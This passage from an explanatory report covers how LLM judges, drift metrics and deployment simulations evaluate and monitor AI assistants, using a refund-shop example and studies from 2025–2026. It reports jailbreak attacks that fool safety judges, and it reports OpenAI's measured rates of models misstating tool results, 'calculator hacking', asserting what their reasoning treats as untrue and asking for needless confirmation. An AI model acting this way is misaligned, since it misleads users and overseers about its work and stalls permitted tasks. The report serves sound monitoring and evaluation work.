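| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using shared error rates in the correction made the error much worse and produced the wrong winner with apparent confidence. Using separate rates removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

PPI++ starts from human labels for a sample of one model's answers, then adjusts for the difference between the judge's average verdict on that sample and on the other answers. When the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the estimate relies mainly on the human labels. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated the lead. On mathematics questions, where the judges were better and the two models were nearly tied, it came close to the truth, while using shared error rates again produced a false winner.

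If the shop replaces the model behind its assistant, it needs new human labels for the new model's replies. Otherwise, scores may improve only because the judge grades the new model's writing style more leniently.

### Rewording or changing the policy

A verdict should depend on what the policy means, not how it is phrased. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested this with four small models of the kind companies use for routine grading. The models read records of AI agents at work and classified each as safe or unsafe under a written policy. The researchers then reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed that each rewording kept its meaning. To separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise, the researchers also reran identical prompts and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between those runs.

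Moving the policy's exceptions into a section at the start changed 9.1 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond noise, the figure the paper highlights. Rearranging the sentences changed 10.4 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts, though it also returned malformed verdicts for about a fifth of the reworded policies. A judge's verdicts need their own format check, and the shop should never count an unreadable verdict as a pass.

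The judges did respond to real changes in policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed between 32 and 71 per cent of verdicts, and all but one of the changes were from unsafe to safe. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6-sol, changed its verdicts no more often after rewording than after an identical rerun. Weng and colleagues still rate it as fragile, because 31 per cent of its changes occurred in clear cases under equivalent wording. Those changes may be ordinary noise, but the noise is also a problem, since 6.3 per cent of its verdicts differed between identical runs.

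Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of safety more radically. Under one new definition, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, even neutral information about harmful topics was unsafe. These definitions should have changed over 15 per cent of the 13 judges' verdicts on a set of 779 prompts in four languages, but only about 5 per cent changed on average. The judges were about as accurate with the original definition as with none.

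The judges could interpret the new rules. When the researchers removed all mention of safety and asked for "category 1" or "category 2" instead, the judges followed the changed definitions more than twice as well. They had apparently been relying on the idea of safety they learned in training. Alloula and colleagues note that the earlier success with a lenient policy involved only four judges and one kind of change.

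If the shop also sells kitchen knives, a judge might keep flagging ordinary talk about sharp blades even though the policy allows it. After each policy change, the shop can test the judge on labelled replies whose correct verdict has changed. A test set containing only replies with the same correct verdict under both policies would not show that the judge is still applying the old one.

### Disagreement between criteria

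Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same replies and asked six yes-or-no questions about each. One group of replies concerned regulated advice and automated decisions, such as credit scores and hiring. The other concerned violence, crime and similar dangers. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance but can handle more than two raters. These are some of the results for English:

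| Question | Judges' raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Violence: does the reply refuse? | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Violence: is the reply safe? | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Advice: does it give enough warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 |
| Advice: is the reply safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 |

The judges agreed on whether advice was safe no more often than chance would predict. Raw agreement was 74 per cent, but judges that give nearly every reply the same label will often agree by chance. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the advice unsafe because it held that a language model should not give such advice, while others accepted it. The study had no human labels, so it does not establish which judges were right, but it does show that they interpreted "safe" differently.

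The researchers also read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and found the model better at assessing what a reply contained than at detecting a missing warning. The shop could therefore ask the grading model directly, "Does the reply tell the customer to stop using the damaged kettle?"

### The effect of answer format

The form of the answer can also change the measured result. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave five models the same 220 questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. Software extracted the multiple-choice answers and compared them with a key, while an LLM judge graded the open-ended ones.

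| What the questions test | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting the urge to agree with the user | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Avoiding social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% |

The model that best resisted agreeing with the user was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 in open-ended answers. Because the grading method changed along with the format, the experiment cannot show whether the models behaved differently or the judge made errors. The shop should not compare scores from different formats or treat a multiple-choice safety score as a measure of how its assistant writes to customers.

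In a larger part of Gringras's study, a keyword search for refusals would have created, reversed or overstated four of five findings. Such a search might count "I can't refund the full price, but here is $8 for a new lid" as a refusal. Gringras does not conclude that simpler software should replace the judge.

### Judges under attack

Judges do worst when someone is trying to make a model misbehave. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four open safety judges with 6,642 human labels of how harmful responses were. The responses came from four open models under five kinds of attack. On data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was below 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

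A different threshold would not have helped much. One judge, scoring one attacked model's responses, gave a harmful response a higher score than a harmless one only 48 to 64 per cent of the time, depending on the attack. Accuracy also varied with the model under attack, so good results on one model's responses did not carry over to another's.

These cases were unusually hard because the researchers labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that a judge would easily have got right. The result therefore doesn't measure accuracy on ordinary customer messages, but it suggests that high agreement on those messages is a poor predictor of performance under attack.

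False alarms from the judge are a bigger problem when an attack makes repeated attempts, because each attempt is another chance for one. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 small variations of a request and counts as successful if the judge flags any response. In one comparison, it appeared to be the most successful attack, but it became the least successful once the researchers accounted for false alarms.

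Engineers can also exploit the judge's mistakes without meaning to. If they rewrite the assistant's instructions 50 times and keep the version with the best grades, they may pick the one that benefits most from those mistakes. New human labels for the chosen version would show whether it is really better.

### When the judge itself changes

The judge is also a language model, so a new version of the judge can change the grades even if the assistant stays the same. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) measured this on a web search task in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*. They kept the prompts fixed, had successive versions of several models grade how well a passage answers a query on a scale from 0 to 3, and compared the grades with human ones.

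When the prompt asked directly for a grade, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with people from 55.8 to 35.6 per cent on one dataset and from 60.3 to 38.7 per cent on another. Across both datasets, 28.0 per cent of grades went from right to wrong. The paper describes this figure as a share of the grades that were previously right, but it fits the paper's accuracy figures only as a share of all grades. If so, the newer model got wrong about half of the grades that the older one got right.

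The effect depended on the prompt. With a second prompt that asked the model to rate the passage against a list of questions, the same update raised exact agreement on both datasets, although 11.5 per cent of grades went from right to wrong. Smaller updates made fewer correct grades wrong. Between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash, the loss under the direct prompt was 2.3 per cent. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite agreed with people more often than version 3.1 did, but 5.7 per cent of grades were ones it got wrong and the older version had got right.

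Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs on one dataset and found that overall accuracy barely varied, so random noise does not explain that family's changes. They also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to classify the new errors and checked 50 of its classifications by hand. With the direct prompt, the most common error was giving too much weight to a single detail. With the list of questions, 18.3 per cent of the new errors were grades that contradicted the model's reasoning.

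For the shop, a small drift in the judge can affect the flagged rate more than a real change in the assistant. If specificity falls from 98 to 97 per cent, the flagged rate rises from 2.1 to 3.1 per cent, and employees see almost 50 per cent more flags even though the replies have not changed. If specificity stays at 98 per cent and the true failure rate doubles, the flagged rate rises by less than 0.1 percentage points.

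The shop can check whether the judge's grading has changed by keeping a fixed set of human-labelled replies and regrading it whenever the judge's model or prompt changes. During a switch, it can run the old and new judges on the same live replies, so that any difference in the grades must come from the judges. Regrading the fixed set on a schedule would also help catch unannounced updates by the provider.

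### Using several judges

In theory, a panel of judges greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 98 per cent, and the panel flags a reply when at least two judges flag it. If their errors are independent, the panel's sensitivity is 89.6 per cent and its specificity is about 99.9 per cent. With one failure per 1,000 replies, about 43 per cent of the panel's flags would be real failures, compared with under 4 per cent for a single judge.

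In practice, model judges often make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three judges were right 51 to 59 per cent of the time overall, but only 17 to 30 per cent of the time on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, the two rates would have been about the same. On some kinds of harmful request, the judges were almost unanimous and usually wrong.

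A panel of judges can still be worth using. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites one study in which several small judges from different model families matched human raters better than one large judge did. It also cites a study in which two judges' grades were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with people's, so neither consistency nor agreement between judges can replace human labels.

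Rewriting unclear criteria until the judges agree does not solve this. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had a model rewrite the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On two of three datasets, neither the judges' agreement with one another nor their agreement with people rose enough to meet targets set in advance. On the third, the judges agreed more with one another but no more with people.

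Disagreement among the judges helps the shop decide which replies an employee should read first. The employee should also read some replies that all the judges passed, because the judges won't disagree when they all make the same mistake.

### Reporting a judge's results

A dashboard that shows only "97.9 per cent of replies passed" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the number. Fiedler recommends stating whether the rate is raw or corrected, and giving the judge's sensitivity and specificity with their margins of error. The report should also give the number of human labels and state whether they were made on replies from the model now under test. When the judge performs poorly, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable result.

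Weng and colleagues propose a "Judge Card" that also reports how often verdicts change after a rerun or an equivalent rewording, and whether they move in the right direction when the policy changes in substance. It records the model version, the date and how unreadable verdicts were handled. The card has to describe the policy in use, because GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four small judges under one policy and the least steady under another.

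### What a judge's pass establishes

A pass on a single reply means that one version of a model, given one prompt, found no breach of the written criteria in the material it received. With the error rates in the example, a pass lowers the chance that the reply is a failure from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,900. This estimate holds only for replies like those in the validation sample. For a message from a skilled attacker, a pass may be little better than chance.

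The judge can compare the assistant's stated reason with the order record, the policy and the customer's message, which a format check cannot do. But like any check that reads only the records, it cannot determine whether the kettle was really broken. In the example, the judge also passes 20 real failures a month along with 97,902 acceptable replies, so an employee who reads only the flagged replies will never see those failures.

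## Monitoring live use

An LLM judge can grade the refund assistant's replies to real customers, but one month's grades do not show whether the assistant is getting better or worse. Live monitoring software regularly measures what customers send and how the assistant responds, and raises an alert when the figures differ too much from those of earlier weeks.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops that the US standards agency NIST held in 2025 with government staff and about 200 outside experts. It gives three reasons to monitor a system after release: to confirm that it works reliably in real conditions, to track drift and unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences of using it in new settings. Participants complained about a lack of accepted standards, and one said it was often unclear "what exactly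 to monitor and how".

### From conversations to an alert

The shop's monitoring could work like this:

1. Software picks 1,000 of the week's 23,000 replies at random, together with the conversations that led to them.
2. It removes names, addresses and account numbers.
3. An LLM judge grades the sampled replies. Simple programs also count things in all 23,000, such as refusals, refund totals and particular words.
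4. The software compares the results with those of earlier weeks.
5. If a difference exceeds a preset limit, it alerts a named employee.

A random sample lets the shop estimate how common a problem is, which complaints alone cannot do.

The judge still needs the order details, so the shop should keep the price, the date and the product. Those details carry some risk, because times and activities can identify a person even without a name. Rao and colleagues quote the phrase "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" for this problem. For example, if the shop reports only weekly totals, it protects customers better but may not see that all the bad replies concern one model of kettle.

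An alert is useful only if someone knows how to respond to it, and one workshop participant said the plan for responding was unclear. The shop could decide in advance to restore last week's instructions if wrong refusals jump, and to send all messages reporting electric shocks to employees if those reports increase.

### Drift in inputs and drift in behaviour

The monitored figures can change because customers send different requests or because the assistant handles the same requests differently. Suppose the shop measures how often the assistant's explanation is unclear, and the rate depends on the topic:

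| Topic | Share of requests | Unclear replies | Share if only inputs drift | Unclear replies if only behaviour drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | 50% | 1% | 40% | 1% |
| Wrong items | 30% | 2% | 30% | 2% |
| Broken goods | 20% | 5% | 30% | 7% |
| Overall rate of unclear replies | | 2.1% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The overall rate rises from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent in both cases. With input drift, the assistant explains each topic as clearly as before, but customers ask more often about the topic it explains worst. With behaviour drift, customers send the same mix of requests, but the assistant has become worse at explaining broken goods.

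The shop can tell whether the inputs or the behaviour have drifted by recalculating this week's rate with the old topic shares. The result is 2.1 per cent if only the inputs have drifted and 2.5 per cent if only the behaviour has. The method fails if requests change within a topic, for example if customers who used to report cracked lids now report cracked bases.

Detecting small changes also requires large samples. By the formula used above for regression suites, the shop would need to grade about 22,000 replies in each of two weeks for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in unclear replies from 2.1 to 2.5 per cent. That is nearly every reply it sends. With 1,000 graded replies a week, it would expect 21 unclear ones before the change and 25 after, a difference well within ordinary variation.

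### The population stability index

A common measure of input drift comes from banking. Banks use credit scoring models to estimate which customers will fail to repay, but may wait a year to find out whether the estimates were right. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) explains that banks therefore check whether current customers still resemble those in the data used to build the model. The shop has a similar reason to watch its inputs, since complaints about wrong decisions can take weeks to arrive.

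The population stability index (PSI) compares the share of each group now, *p*, with its share in the baseline, *q*:

PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) ln(*p*/*q*)

If a group's share has grown, both factors are positive, and if it has shrunk, both are negative. Every change therefore adds to the total, and growth in one group cannot cancel shrinkage in another. For the shift in the shop's requests from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30, the calculation is:

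| Topic | *p* − *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcels | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Wrong items | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken goods | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | 0.063 |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to measuring the quality of medical data, gives a rule of thumb that a PSI below 0.1 means a very slight change and one above 0.2 means a significant change. Other users set the upper threshold at 0.25. The shop's PSI of about 0.06 would not trigger an alert at any of these thresholds, even though requests about broken goods have grown by half.

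Rare topics barely affect the index. If reports of electric shocks rise tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent of requests, they add only about 0.02 to the PSI. The shop needs a separate alert for each topic where a mistake could injure someone.

du Pisanie and colleagues also discuss the criticism that the customary limits ignore the sample size and the number of groups. If the shop compares two weeks with 1,000 requests each, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.063 less than once in a million comparisons. The change is almost certainly real, even though the rule of thumb calls it very slight. But if the shop divides 200 requests a week into 20 equally common topics, the PSI averages about 0.2 when nothing has changed.

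A high PSI, like a canary alarm, doesn't show what caused a change or whether the change is harmful. For example, if the shop replaces the program that sorts messages into topics, each topic's share may change even though customers are writing the same things as before.

### Simulating a deployment

A company can separate the two kinds of drift more cleanly by giving a new model the conversations that an old one has already had. OpenAI published a large test of this in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, use the following method:

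1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the instructions for the grading model, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
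5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging self-harm, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

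The researchers made their GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones after the release but before looking at the outcomes.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first tested whether the simulation could predict if a behaviour would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's existing tests, which consist of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Those tests cover nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases gave 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92 per cent), and the existing tests did so in seven (54 per cent). Three of the existing tests' six misses were for extremist content, where they had found no failures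 in either the old or the new model and so could not predict a direction. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation's lead was smaller, with 20 correct predictions to the existing tests' 16.

The simulation did less well against a much simpler forecast that every behaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better (p = 0.66). The no-change forecast is hard to beat when a new model behaves like the old one, as GPT-5.4 did in many categories. The simulation had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories where the behaviour's frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A company most wants to know about these larger changes, but it can't tell which categories they are in until after the release.

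The forecasts for individual behaviours ranged from very good to badly wrong. These are some of the rates per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as fact what its reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
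| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

"Calculator hacking" means that the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a steep fall in this behaviour, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Errors this large are unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. But a company deciding whether to release a model cannot tell in advance which forecasts will be far off.

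To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations again. Because these inputs matched real use, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulation itself. This was the source of most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from the live service, a mismatch they have since corrected. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

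The study also shows why one earlier week is a poor baseline for live monitoring. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more between weeks with the same model than from one model to the next. Edits to the system prompt may explain part of that variation. The shop should compare each week with several earlier ones and record every edit to the system prompt.

### What the simulation leaves out

Williams and colleagues put the threshold for the audit to find a new behaviour in GPT-5.4 at about 0.003 per cent, or 3 in 100,000, which is about 20 occurrences in the sample of 700,000 real conversations. The calculation assumes that there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour and that the audit never misses one that occurs at least ten times. The audit found no new kind in GPT-5.4's conversations. The only evidence that it can find one is that it would have caught calculator hacking, a fairly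 common behaviour, before the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI says that its simulation for measuring known behaviours cannot be expected to work for those that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

The study left out several kinds of traffic:

- temporary chats and conversations with file attachments
- users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models
- OpenAI's own employees
- business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise
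- software that reaches the models through OpenAI's developer interface
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent

If the shop's refund assistant ran on an OpenAI model, it would use the developer interface, and the published rates exclude that traffic. The shop can therefore learn little from them about how often its assistant will misbehave.

The simulation also produces only one reply per conversation, so it cannot show how customers would react to the new model. The same model grades the simulated and real replies, so any consistent mistake it makes will affect both sets of grades, and the forecast could closely match the outcome even if both are wrong.

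Replayed conversations look real, and GPT-5.2 mistook them for tests about as rarely as it did live traffic. Before switching models, the shop could have the new one answer last month's messages and then grade the replies, but it would have to prevent the new model from issuing refunds during the test. OpenAI faced a similar problem with about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex, because an unreleased model with real tools could damage real files. The researchers therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and a third model tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the imitator could consult the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, that rose to 49.5 per cent, about what guessing would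 give.

Outsiders can make similar but less accurate forecasts from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

### The goblins in GPT-5 models

The simulation measures behaviours that somebody has listed or that an audit flags as misbehaviour. In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, a habit that was not on any such list.

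OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the history. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the search. They found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem alarming, but with GPT-5.4 employees and users noticed a larger one, and OpenAI investigated again.

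This time the company compared groups of users. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and the "Nerdy" one produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Per response, it mentioned goblins almost 80 times as often as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward used to train this personality, which tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures. The habit then spread to answers given without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training data.

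OpenAI withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

Counting a word is easy, and OpenAI could have counted "goblin" from the start, but nobody had a reason to choose that word before people noticed it. The company also describes no evaluation score that fell. A monitor could instead compare the frequency of every word before and after a release and list those that rose most. A person would still have to read the list, because the news and the seasons also change people's vocabulary. When OpenAI looked for other creatures, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also tics, but that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

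The goblins were mostly harmless, but the same kind of monitoring gap could hide a more serious habit. For example, the refund assistant might gradually tell more customers that small cracks are normal. Each reply might pass an LLM judge, since small cracks sometimes are normal, and the problem would be visible only in the trend.

### Grok's altered instructions

The change to Grok on X was sudden and much more conspicuous. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, an employee of its developer, xAI, altered the chatbot's instructions without authorisation. Grok then began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including ones about video games, baseball and the name of a streaming service (Newsday, 2025).

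Users noticed the change in Grok's replies that Wednesday afternoon, and CNBC's reporters reproduced the behaviour from several accounts (CNBC, *Musk's Grok AI chatbot says it 'appears that I was instructed'*, 2025). By Thursday the altered replies had largely stopped. xAI published its explanation late that day, nearly two days after the change. It has not said whether any automated check raised an alarm.

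At least three simple measurements could have revealed the problem:

- Software could have compared the live instructions with the last approved version every minute. The comparison is exact and needs no judgement about Grok's answers.
- A word count would have shown a jump. Ars Technica's *xAI's Grok suddenly can't stop bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa* (2025) describes a search of Grok's replies for "genocide" or "Boer" that returned dozens if not hundreds of irrelevant answers.
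- A monitor could have measured how similar Grok's answers to different questions were. The computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent Grok a photo from a dog show and got the same topic. She told reporters that its answers made nearly identical points whatever the question.

The second measurement requires someone to choose the words, but the other two would work for any topic. A canary prompt posted on X itself would probably also have worked, because almost any question could trigger the fault.

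A format check or a latency alert would not have caught these replies, which were fluent and on time. VentureBeat describes them as coherent and sometimes nuanced. A judge that saw each reply with the user's question could easily have marked it as irrelevant. But a judge that read only the replies, or a small sample from the previous week, might have missed the fault or found it days later.

The employee had bypassed xAI's review process for such edits. The company promised stricter controls, began to publish Grok's instructions, and announced a team that would watch around the clock for incidents "not caught by automated systems". Comparing the instructions with an approved version helps only if the approved version is safe. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and xAI removed an instruction from its prompt, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself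 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Because the instructions were public, outsiders could more easily trace further edits that month, line by line, and *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents several within one week. But users still saw the bad replies first. xAI credited "the millions of users on X" with helping it identify problems quickly, according to CBS News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot on X, posts antisemitic comments, later deleted*.

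### The Codex complaints

In autumn 2025, a growing number of users said that Codex had become worse. The complaints began around the release of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September. OpenAI's main product metrics and its employees' own use showed no decline. Tibo (2025) writes in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the Codex team still assigned some of its best engineers to investigate full time.

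The team gave users a better way to report problems, which linked each report to the exact hardware that had served the conversation. Engineers were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. They also ran evaluations on each type of hardware and each recent version of the program, and moved all OpenAI employees to the set-up that customers used. They found no single large fault, but several smaller ones:

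| What users experienced | What the team found | Why the overall figures looked normal |
|---|---|---|
| Lower quality | Some older hardware performed slightly worse | The figures combined all hardware |
| Loss of accuracy in long sessions | Accuracy fell each time Codex summarised the conversation to free up space | Short sessions were unaffected |
| Tasks that took too long | The model sometimes retried tasks with longer and longer time limits | Average latency had improved |
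| Answers that changed language in mid-sentence | A bug in constrained decoding | It affected fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions |

Even if the language bug had made every affected session fail, the overall success rate would have fallen by less than a quarter of a percentage point. But the bug was easy to measure, because a small program can detect Korean in an answer to an English question. The team could also have compared hardware types before anyone complained, because it already had evaluations to run on them, but it did not routinely break down the results by hardware or by the number of summaries in a session.

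Some of the change came from users connecting more external tools to Codex, which OpenAI's evaluations suggest works best with simple set-ups. This is input drift, and a user who experiences it will reasonably report that Codex has become worse. The team also ruled out several suspected causes, including web search, two months of prompt changes, and two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model. Users' reports were therefore good evidence that something was wrong with some sessions, but the engineers needed controlled tests to find out what.

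Tibo writes that OpenAI would keep a permanent team to study how Codex performs in real use. The shop could start more cheaply by breaking down its existing figures by product, conversation length and assistant version. It will probably get more false alarms as it adds groups.

### Exposure before detection

Live monitoring covers requests that nobody thought to test, in the proportions customers actually send them. It can also catch faults outside the assistant, such as an outdated refund policy. But a monitor can count a bad reply only after the assistant produces it, and by then a customer has usually read it. Anthropic lists this as a drawback of production monitoring, along with noisy signals and the lack of known right answers to grade against.

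The number of customers affected depends on what share of replies the shop grades. If it grades 1,000 of 23,000 replies and needs ten bad ones to raise an alert, about 230 customers will have received a bad reply by then. Grading every reply would cut that to about ten but cost 23 times as much.

The shop could instead have the judge grade each reply before it is sent and hold back any that fail. At the error rates in the earlier example, this would also hold back about 2,000 acceptable replies a month. It is more practical to do this only for messages about shocks, smoke and cracked appliances, where a dangerous answer would be worse than a delay.

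A company can also let its own staff use a new system first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed failures that existing evaluations had missed, and that the company paused access. But employees may not use a system as customers do. The shop's staff, for example, know the refund policy and are unlikely to write angry, confused messages.

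Releasing a new version to a few customers first limits the harm from faults that only customers would find. Suppose a new version gives a bad reply to one request in 50. About 460 customers will receive a bad reply in the first week if everyone gets the new version, but only about 23 will if 5 per cent get it. In the smaller release, the shop has just 1,150 replies from the new version, so it should grade all of them. A fault that affects one reply in 1,000 would probably appear about once among them, and a single bad reply is easy to mistake for an ordinary error.

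## Why a clean record does not rule out rare or hidden failures

Suppose the shop grades 1,000 of a week's 23,000 replies and finds none that tells a customer to keep using a dangerous appliance. Statisticians use the rule of three to calculate how common such advice could still plausibly be.

### The rule of three

If each reply is dangerous with the same probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* replies are all safe with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5 per cent of the time, we solve:

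(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*. For 1,000 safe replies, the limit is 0.3 per cent, which would still allow 69 dangerous replies among the week's 23,000, though the true rate could be zero.

Supporting a lower rate takes proportionally more clean trials:

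| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 100,000 replies a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | About a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | Three months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 25 years |

A failure rate of 1 in 10 million would hardly matter to the shop, but it would to a large provider. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, such a failure would happen about 250 times a day. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated deployments would probably miss it. A simulation of a million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing even one example.

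The rule also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80 per cent of them, the limit rises to 3.75/*n*. The assistant must stay the same throughout. A new model or new instructions restart the count, so collecting 25 years of replies from one version is not realistic.

Testing the riskiest requests more heavily can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose one request in 1,000 reports a shock or smoke. If the assistant answers 3,000 such requests safely, the limit for that group is 0.1 per cent, which corresponds to one dangerous reply per million requests overall. Without testing this group separately, the shop would need 3 million clean trials to reach the same overall limit. The reduction depends on dangerous replies occurring only in that group. Williams and colleagues suggest a similar approach for future simulations, but warn that it would miss failures that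 arise from a model's new abilities and that old conversations do not trigger.

### Many runs of the same prompts

If the shop runs 100 canary prompts every hour for a year, that is 876,000 runs. If none of them produces a dangerous answer, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1 in 292,000, but only for the average failure rate on those 100 prompts.

Customers send requests that are not among the shop's 100 test prompts. Suppose a share *s* of all requests always leads to a dangerous answer. If the shop had drawn its prompts at random from live traffic, the probability that none came from this group would be (1 − *s*)¹⁰⁰, so a clean result would rule out only values of *s* above about 3 per cent. Running the same prompts for another year would not lower that limit, but adding 100 new random prompts would halve it. Canary prompts are seldom a random sample, and when they aren't,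 even the 3 per cent limit doesn't hold.

Small changes in a request's wording can greatly change how often a model answers harmfully. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. For a request about how best to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4 would answer harmfully about once in a million runs with the original wording and about once in five with the riskiest rewording. A tester who ran the original wording 100,000 times would probably never see a harmful answer.

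Repetition is useful for a different purpose, which is finding failures that a prompt causes only occasionally. Angell and colleagues gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared one answer at temperature zero with 10,000 answers at temperature 1:

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer in one run | Requests with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
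| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

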